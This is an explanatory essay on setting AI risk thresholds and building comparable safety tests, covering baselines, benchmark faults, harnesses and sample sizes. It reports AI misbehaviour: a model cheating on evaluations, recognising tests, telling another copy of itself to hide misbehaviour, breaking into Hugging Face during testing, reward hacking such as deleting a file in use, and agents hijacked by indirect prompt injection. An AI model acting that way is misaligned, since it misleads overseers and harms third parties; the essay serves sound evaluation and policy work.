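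These acceptance criteria combine a capability threshold with an argument about risk, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. But two companies can follow the same procedure and set their tiers at very different levels. METR (2025) updated its template in November, drawing mainly on the Code's safety chapter and including a section on risk tiers. It warned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A regulator who reads both companies' justifications could press them to set more similar tiers, but the Code does not specify a number to aim for.

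Murphy and other Berkeley researchers have also recommended specific levels. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) proposes thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories. The categories include weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy. They also include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta set no thresholds in their frontier frameworks. The paper recommends aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds because AI is advancing quickly and the data are limited. In the hospital example, a standard-setter who believed there were twenty attackers but could not rule out forty might choose 1.5% now instead of waiting for a better count. This safety margin would sometimes restrict a model whose risk was within the tolerated level.

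The US proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would have the government set the levels. It calls for a common hazard scale modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from a release could reach. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with stricter laboratory rules at each level. Each level of the AI scale would likewise have its own required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

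The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would write the scale together. They would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan to put it into practice. The proposal treats the scale as the foundation for everything else because, without it, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts are less certain how to assign liability.

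Under this arrangement, the agencies that track terrorists and hostile states would help decide how much ability is dangerous in the hands of those groups, which would bring together information that is now scattered. But the comparison with nuclear material and pathogens has limits. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium at a site, and the amount stays the same until somebody moves it. A model's measured ability depends on how well testers bring it out, and it can grow after release as users build better tools around the same weights. A model that the agencies correctly placed at level 2 in January might belong at level 3 by June, so the scale would need rules for reassessment. Six months is also a short time to set thresholds that Anthropic has found hard to define even for itself. The agencies could meet the deadline with rough levels, as the Berkeley researchers advise, if they also planned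 to revise them.

### Added risk compared with what

Cyberattacks on hospitals already cause deaths, and would continue to if every AI company closed. For dangers like this, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk, the increase a model causes, rather than total risk. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system acting outside human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly separates High capabilities, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from Critical capabilities, which could open new ones.

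Measuring an increase requires choosing a baseline, which could be a world without AI, one with the models already on sale, or one with competitors' models but not the company's own. The choice matters most when companies release models often. Suppose five releases each raise the hospital attackers' success rate by half a percentage point, with the same twenty groups and $500 million of harm. The limit on added harm is still $100 million a year.

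| Release | Success rate | Added harm compared with the previous release | Added harm compared with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| 2 | 2.0% | $50 million | $100 million |
| 3 | 2.5% | $50 million | $150 million |
| 4 | 3.0% | $50 million | $200 million |
| 5 | 3.5% | $50 million | $250 million |

Suppose five successive releases each raise the success rate by half a percentage point, and the allowance is one point. If each company compares its model with the one before, all five pass, but the success rate rises from 1% to 3.5% and expected harm from $100 million to $350 million a year. This can happen even if the models come from five different companies, each adding only a little risk. If every company instead measures from the original 1%, the second release uses up the allowance and the third needs better safeguards.

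Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Frontier Model Forum's draft system for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer. Because that baseline moves as models and tools improve, the same jailbreak might earn a lower score in 2028 than in 2026. This comparison helps a security team decide which flaw to fix first, but if companies used it to decide on releases, each new model would make the next one look safer. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

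Defenders of the moving baseline reply that withholding what is already available prevents no harm. If anyone can download a model that raises attackers' success to 3%, a company that holds back an equally capable one loses customers without preventing attacks, because the attackers will use the other model. Lawyers use a "but for" test to decide whether harm would have happened without the defendant's action, and here it would have. There is also some reason to think that attackers will look for the least protected model. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, predicts in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a very large attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or one with downloadable weights.

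The reply is strong when the other model is permanently available to the same people, at a similar cost and with as little effort. Downloadable weights can meet these conditions. A rival's paid service often does not, because the rival can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. If two companies offer equally dangerous services, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change nothing while the other's remains, even though they could remove the danger by both withdrawing. Koessler and colleagues warn that the problem is worse if a company also counts the models it expects competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

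A common standard could use both comparisons, but for different decisions. The harm added since a fixed date would determine when the whole group has to strengthen its safeguards or take the problem to the government. The comparison with what is already available would determine whether it is worth making one company withhold a model. Without the fixed-date comparison, nobody would be responsible for the rise from 1% to 3.5%.

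Even a fixed baseline needs occasional revision. If hospitals improve their defences, the success rate without AI may fall from 1% to 0.5%, and keeping the old figure would understate what the models add. But the body in charge of the standard should make such changes openly and date them, because nobody has to defend a change that happens automatically with each release.

### How much harm to tolerate

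The $100 million limit in the example was arbitrary, and a real standard would need a reason for its number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that it is still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Regulators in other industries have sometimes looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. More often they have copied a number from another industry or country. Only a few, mainly in shipping, seem to have weighed costs against benefits systematically.

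Copying risk thresholds from other industries works better for some risks than for others. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that a given person will die, but they disagree widely about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a probability of one in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat one in a billion as unacceptable. An AI standard based on the Swiss rules would therefore be at least a thousand times stricter than one based on the British rules.

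A cost-benefit calculation would have to include benefits that are hard to price. Maritime regulators borrowed from aviation a ratio of benefit to deaths, and estimated the benefits from company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because the value of a fundamental scientific advance may never appear in the developer's accounts.

A single figure for expected harm also counts ten attacks that each cost $500 million the same as one that costs $5 billion. Some regulators deliberately treat the larger event as worse. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the tolerated yearly probability is one in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths and one in 10 million for an accident with 100, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. A similar rule for AI would be much stricter about pandemics than about fraud, even where the expected losses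 were equal.

The standard also has to specify which harms it adds up. Some frontier AI laws define critical incidents or risks partly by severity, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the twenty hypothetical hospital attacks would individually cause $1 billion in damage, so a standard that counted only billion-dollar incidents would exclude them all, even if they all succeeded in the same year. With separate $100 million limits for cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control, a company could add $300 million of expected harm without exceeding any of them. US regulators of rocket launches replaced three separate limits, each of about 30 in a million, with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total roughly the same. The period matters too, because a limit on harm within twelve months might miss a biological weapon that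 takes several years to develop.

Many industries set two risk limits instead of one. Above the upper limit, the activity may not go ahead. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For the public near a British nuclear plant, the upper limit is a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Critics call the rule for the middle band vague, but it would at least keep an AI company from ignoring every risk under the upper limit. In the hospital example, a developer whose model added $90 million of expected harm would still have to pay $5 million for monitoring that cut the harm in half.

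### Who should choose the level

The people who benefit from a release are often not the people it endangers. Suppose the hospital model would earn its developer $150 million a year in profit and add $200 million of expected harm, nearly all of it to patients, hospitals and insurers. If the developer did not have to compensate them, it would gain from releasing the model even though the harm exceeded its profit. Users would benefit too, and their gains might make the release worthwhile overall, but the developer has little reason to count either those gains or the harm accurately. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the tolerated level of risk, and that companies should set it only if regulators do not.

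As of early December 2026, AI companies in the United States largely set their own thresholds for deploying a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access, with oversight from a committee of its own foundation's board. The White House Accord remains voluntary, and President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

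People both outside and inside the companies have pushed for a different arrangement. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in asking the Senate to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Amodei's proposals of 30 November include safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further.

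Governments also have mixed interests. They answer to the people who would suffer an attack, and they pay for much of the emergency response. But they also buy frontier models for their armed forces and want their own companies to stay ahead. AP notes that Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market. A government with those priorities might choose a higher risk threshold than the public would. Public consultation, which US nuclear regulators used for their safety goals, would at least force the government to explain its choice.

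In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want only neutral funders from outside the industry to pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies help to pay for shared testing equipment. That would reduce one conflict of interest, but whoever writes the specifications will still need the companies' knowledge of what the models can do.

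The worked example suggests dividing the job between government and technical experts. A government could choose how much harm to tolerate, which is a political judgment, and estimate the number of attackers, which depends partly on secret intelligence. Technical experts, including those at the companies, could then work out which test result corresponds to that limit on harm. The government could publish the resulting capability threshold without revealing how many groups it was watching. Outsiders would then have to trust an estimate they could not check, so a cleared independent reviewer would need to see the inputs.

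A national government would still be choosing for people in other countries, because companies sell their models worldwide and a cyberattack can hit any connected system. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced plans for its own mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies. The same day, it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no thresholds for which companies or models the rules will cover.

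## Building tests that give every company the same answer

Two honest companies that share a threshold could test the same model on the same simulated network attacks and report success rates of 30% and 60%, because one of them gave the model better tools, counted its shortcuts as successes or ran the test too few times. To get the same answer, they have to agree on these choices before anyone sees a result. In 2026, well-known tests had problems at almost every step.

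### Defining the ability and choosing the tasks

A test designer can build a test from a definition such as "can take over a fifty-machine company network with ordinary defences, within a day and without human help", but would have to guess what "dangerous at cyberattacks" means. The companies also need to be able to read the definition. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but had decided not to release it publicly. The test questions can stay secret, but a company that doesn't know what they measure can't prepare safeguards for a model about to cross the threshold.

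The definition should also separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Engineers from rival companies can probably agree on whether a model took over the network, but they may not agree on whether it behaved well when a user asked for the right dose of a drug, one of Anthropic's examples of a harmless request with a high risk of unintended harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls safety benchmarks normative because somebody has to decide what a good answer is before anyone can score one. Capability thresholds mostly need tests of what a model can do, while a rule that models must stay within their authorised scope needs tests of what they tend to do.

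Next, the designer chooses tasks to represent the ability being tested. A score on a replica of a hospital network is informative about real hospitals only if the replica has similar weaknesses, defenders and dead ends. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also simplifies reality, using small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

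Many safety tests send a model one prompt and score one reply, which poorly simulates a patient attacker. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model may respond properly at first and then give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context. Anthropic wants tests to follow whole conversations. It also warns against relying on refusal rates, which would give a perfect score to a model that refused every request.

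Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. It gives a model one score for potentially harmful answers and another for needless refusals. If a company lowers the first score by making its model refuse more, the second will show any increase in needless refusals.

### When the tasks are faulty

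SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark with tasks from the histories of real software projects. The model has to add a feature, and hidden tests check whether its code works. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter went through the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents then investigated each suspect task in its original code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each one. The agents' route found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Most of the faults were of four kinds:

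- tests that demanded a particular way of writing the code, and so failed correct solutions;
- prompts that left out something the hidden tests required;
- tests that checked too little, and so passed incomplete solutions;
- prompts that pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

Some of these faults make a model look weaker than it is, and others make it look stronger. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task.

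In a test of dangerous ability, tasks that reject correct solutions matter most because they understate what a model can do. Suppose a standard requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 75%, but three in ten tasks reject every correct solution. A model that solved all the other tasks would score 70% and be released with the weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's reviewers looked closely only at the 286 flagged tasks, so they would have missed faults in the other 445. They also disagreed about what was wrong. The engineers found under-checking, their most common fault, in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' route found it in 4.1%. A shared test would need an audit like this before any company used it. The reviewers would need to come from several companies, because the company whose model has just crossed the threshold has the most to gain from finding faults. Stanford AIMS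 Lab's *BenchRisk* could provide a checklist. It rates the reliability of benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail and 196 ways to reduce those problems.

### The harness can change the result more than the model

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% and 99.9%. In its Standard harness, a model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

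| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra would fall below an 80% threshold at every effort level in one harness and above it at every level in the other. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, so a shared test can't assume that the highest effort setting will bring out the most ability.

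The difference predates Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many outlets compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. Even a careful source can omit the harness. OpenAI's launch page quotes the head of the ARC Prize Foundation on Astra beating the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the quote doesn't mention that this was in the Provider Adapter harness.

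ARC Prize now reports both results. It considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, since every model gets the same interface. But the higher score matters more for a danger threshold, because attackers will use whatever software gets the most out of a model. A shared standard could compare companies on a common harness and apply the threshold to the best result from any harness outsiders could plausibly build or buy.

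Under that rule, a company could gain a competitive advantage by putting less effort into elicitation. A company that spent three months improving its harness might raise its model's score above the threshold and have to restrict the model, while a rival that spent an afternoon could report a lower score and sell to everyone. The standard would therefore have to set a minimum number of engineers, amount of time and amount of computing, and specify which version of the model to test. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. An outside group without these might have measured noticeably weaker capabilities.

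Even an identical harness can run differently on different computers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reproduced the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 before publishing its own SWE-bench Pro results. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware and describes faults that the group found and fixed in the testing software during its first large runs. Requiring every laboratory to reproduce a known result before testing a new model would catch many such errors with little effort.

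### How to count cheating

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

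The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the longest tasks are left with no data.
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

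If a standard set its threshold at 40 hours, the model would pass under the first method and face restrictions under the other two. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

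Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. The coding company Cursor examined this on SWE-bench Pro, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor. In 63% of the successful attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the model had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web. Counting all of those attempts as failures would have lowered its score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model still scored 73.0%, so it could evidently have done much of that work itself.

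When testers have the resources, Cursor's approach of closing the loophole and running the task again is better than any of METR's three options. When they don't, a standard should set one rule in advance and require testers to publish the results under the other options too. The choice of rule also depends on the ability being tested. Breaking into the scoring system is little evidence of whether a model can design a database, but it is direct evidence of skill at breaking into systems. A cyber evaluation that recorded it only as a failure would miss the skill it was meant to measure.

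### Keeping the questions secret

SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-bench Pro, was a standard measure of coding ability from August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) rejected it partly because of contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. A contaminated model may simply repeat a memorized solution. On SWE-bench Pro, some models also copied solutions, in this case from the projects' histories. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the test for that reason even before OpenAI's audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

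A held-out test avoids contamination as long as it stays secret. Scale AI publishes 500 of the Fortress prompts and keeps others private, which also lets it detect memorisation. If a model scores 90% on the public prompts and 70% on private ones of the same difficulty, its developer has probably trained on the public set, deliberately or not.

Test questions become less secret each time someone uses them. A tester who examines a closed model through its developer's API has to send the questions to the developer's computers, where staff could in principle save them. The developer could promise not to keep the questions, or the tester could use each one only once. The two could also run the model on computers that neither fully controls, though developers may be unwilling to let their weights leave their own computers.

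Held-out tests are also harder to check. OpenAI's auditors, and anyone who doubted them, could inspect the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. A company whose model crosses a threshold on a secret test has to trust that the questions were sound. An independent reviewer could see the whole test under a confidentiality agreement, and the standard-setter could publish old questions after replacing them.

The test environment also needs to be isolated, both to keep scores valid and to protect outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites the breach as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge before release. An open internet connection may make a cyber test more realistic, but it can also let the model attack real systems.

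### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can change its behaviour, as a driver slows down for a speed camera, so the results may not reflect how it normally behaves. It can refuse requests it would normally grant, or perform worse on purpose so that its developer underestimates it. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

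METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would catch something worse. A clean result from a later model would be hard to interpret, because the developer might have trained the bad behaviour out or trained the model to hide it. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, and it thinks a traditional pre-deployment test can't settle which explanation is right without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

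Two models may get the same score on a shared test for different reasons, since one may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Testers can check for this by giving a model each task twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names and a tidy folder of files, and once with material that looks like ordinary work. If a model stays within its permissions in 99% of the obvious tests and 90% of the realistic ones, the 90% is the better guide to what customers will see, and the gap shows that the model's behaviour depends on the setting. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that the model behaves the same in both settings, because it might have recognised both versions as tests.

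Real incidents make more convincing test material than invented ones. Kumari reports that OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tests its monitoring systems against both recorded and simulated incidents. Testers can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the reasoning text. Such training would put pressure on a model to conceal its intentions there. A rival that did it might get cleaner-looking results, so a common standard would also have to include a rule on this.

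### What ten runs can prove

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tests whether models can complete an entire attack on a practice network. In April 2026, one version of a model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, a later version finished it in 6 of 10. Ten runs per version are too few to conclude that the first version's true success rate is below a 50% threshold and the second's is above it.

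Ten runs are too few to tell which side of a 50% threshold a model is on. The exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 goes from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten runs, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times equally rarely. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Both intervals contain 50%, so either result could come from a model above or below the threshold.

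The results don't even show that the later version is better. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, chance alone would split the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

If a standard ignored sampling error and restricted any model that succeeded in at least five of ten runs, it would often misjudge whether a model's true success rate was above a 50% threshold. It would restrict a model with a true rate of 40% about 37% of the time and clear one with a true rate of 60% about 17% of the time. More runs reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the confidence interval narrows to about 21–40%, clearly below the threshold. With 60 successes in 100, it is about 49.7–69.7%, which still includes 50%.

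Some uncertainty will always remain, so the standard has to specify which end of the interval to compare with the threshold. If a model needs strict safeguards unless the whole interval is below 50%, both of AISI's results would trigger them. If it needs them only when the whole interval is above 50%, neither would. The first rule gives developers a reason to pay for more runs, because only a precise result can show that a model is safe, while the second rewards them for testing as little as possible. The first rule is better for severe harms, even though it will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

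Repeating tests to get more precise results is expensive, and Axios reports that rapidly rising computing costs are already putting pressure on researchers who evaluate frontier models. Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, so ten repeats would cost about $261,000 for one model on one benchmark. A body that tested every release from six companies would have to reserve long series of runs for models near a threshold. If a model fails its first twenty attempts at a task with a 50% threshold, there is little reason to run eighty more.

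A model can pass every run of a test and still have a high failure rate if the runs are few. If a model completes 300 independent runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing so. With enough runs, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Ten runs are too few for that approximation, and the exact limit after ten runs without a failure is 26%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

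The test runs also have to resemble what the model will face. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models. For two of the models, no attack produced a jailbreak that worked across a whole category of dangerous requests. By the same arithmetic, the success rate against those two is below about 0.2%, but only for attacks like the ones FAR.AI tried.

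Independent runs are also hard to get. Testers who run 30 tasks ten times each have 300 runs, but if the model always does the same thing on a given task, the repeats add no information. The testers then have only 30 independent results and an upper limit of about 9.5%. Adding new tasks is usually more useful than repeating old ones.

Finally, the standard has to stop companies from submitting only their best results. The model with a true rate of 60% passes a ten-run test 17% of the time. If its developer could take the test five times and submit the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about 60%. Medical researchers, who face the same temptation, register their trials before starting them. AI companies could similarly register each test, including the number of runs and the scoring rule, and report every result.

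### How long a test lasts

In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set in June, leaving 43 problems.

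Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If an industry body spent two years negotiating over a benchmark, the benchmark could easily stop being useful before the negotiations ended.

Saturation matters less when the threshold is far below the top of the scale. If a score of 50% triggers strict safeguards and every leading model gets 98%, the test can't rank those models, but it can still identify when a smaller company's model reaches 50%. But the test is useless for the next threshold, which separates a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. A standard-setter therefore needs a harder test ready before models approach the limit of the current one.

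When the group of companies switches to a new test, it has to convert the old threshold into a score on the new one. It could run several models on both tests for a few months. If the old threshold was 50%, and models that score around 50% on the old test score around 20% on the new one, the new threshold becomes 20%. This works only if both tests rank the models in roughly the same order. If a model passes the old test comfortably and fails the new one, the tests measure different abilities, and the companies have to decide again how much of the newly tested ability is too much.

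In his July essay proposing a standards body, Hassabis called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*), and his plan includes renewing the tests quarterly. Frequent changes keep the questions fresh but leave less time to audit each set. Given the experience with SWE-bench Pro, it would be safer to add a batch of audited questions each quarter and retire the oldest than to replace the whole test.

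### Testing together

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models through special API access. In the tests of hallucination, the tendency to make up facts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

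Which company did better depends on the scoring. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 3 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. The second gives 60 correct answers, compared with the first's 27, but also ten times as many wrong ones. The exercise showed this difference but did not settle which behaviour was better, and it did not produce a common scale because each company used its own tests. The exercise also depended on goodwill. Shortly after the research, Anthropic withdrew API access from another OpenAI team over an alleged breach of its terms, though OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted to make such collaboration more regular.

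Governments have concentrated on whether different testers get the same result. In the first joint exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, use of several languages, and hallucination about documents they had supplied. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. In July 2025, members of the network tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber abilities. They were more interested in working out how to test agents than in rating the models. Small differences in method are likely to matter more when testing an agent that takes hundreds of steps than when testing academic knowledge.

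AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to a finished standard. It tests a system with prompts from twelve categories of hazard and gives it one of five grades based on how often its answers break the rules. The top grade, Excellent, has an absolute limit of fewer than one violation in a thousand answers. The other four grades compare the system's violation rate with a reference rate from openly available models. A system is Very Good if its rate is less than half the reference rate, Good if it is between half and one and a half times that rate, Fair if it is up to three times, and Poor if it is higher.

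Grading against a reference makes results easy to understand, but a model's grade can change when the model has not. If a system breaks the rules in 3% of its answers and the reference does so in 4%, the system is graded Good. If MLCommons later adopts a better reference that breaks them in 1.5%, the same system's grade drops to Fair. This may be what a customer choosing between chatbots wants, but a deployment threshold needs a fixed limit, for the same reason that added risk needs a fixed baseline. AILuminate's first version also used only single prompts. MLCommons has since added a test that establishes a baseline grade and then measures the system again under attack.

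Companies and governments also collaborated on a contest in 2026, described in Dziemian (2026), *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Gray Swan, an AI security company, designed it with the British AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and websites, a technique NIST calls indirect prompt injection. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

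Gray Swan went further on 1 December 2026, when it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models from different companies do on the same tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, keeps the questions private, tests new releases on them and publishes every result.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring rule by cheating. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's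 Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Other Google models had the best results on prompt injection, so a single overall ranking would hide how results vary from one risk to another.

The differences between the companies at the top and bottom of the reward-hacking table are too large to be due to chance. The gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 is harder to interpret. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would also score 0.8%. A customer who needed that kind of work would find the model much less reliable than the average suggests.

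The number of attempts matters too. Gray Swan reports biological misuse as the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, which is 2.9% for Astra. The prompt-injection results give the chance of at least one success in 15 attacks. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance for one would become about 36% for 15, so a pass mark of "below 5%" would be much stricter for 15 attempts than for one.

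The tracker provides comparable results but sets no threshold. Its four catastrophic risk areas are chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They do not include the cyberattacks that led OpenAI to restrict Astra. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it is also developing 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open model did worst on prompt injection. A standards body that adopted the tracker would therefore want its own check on the tests.

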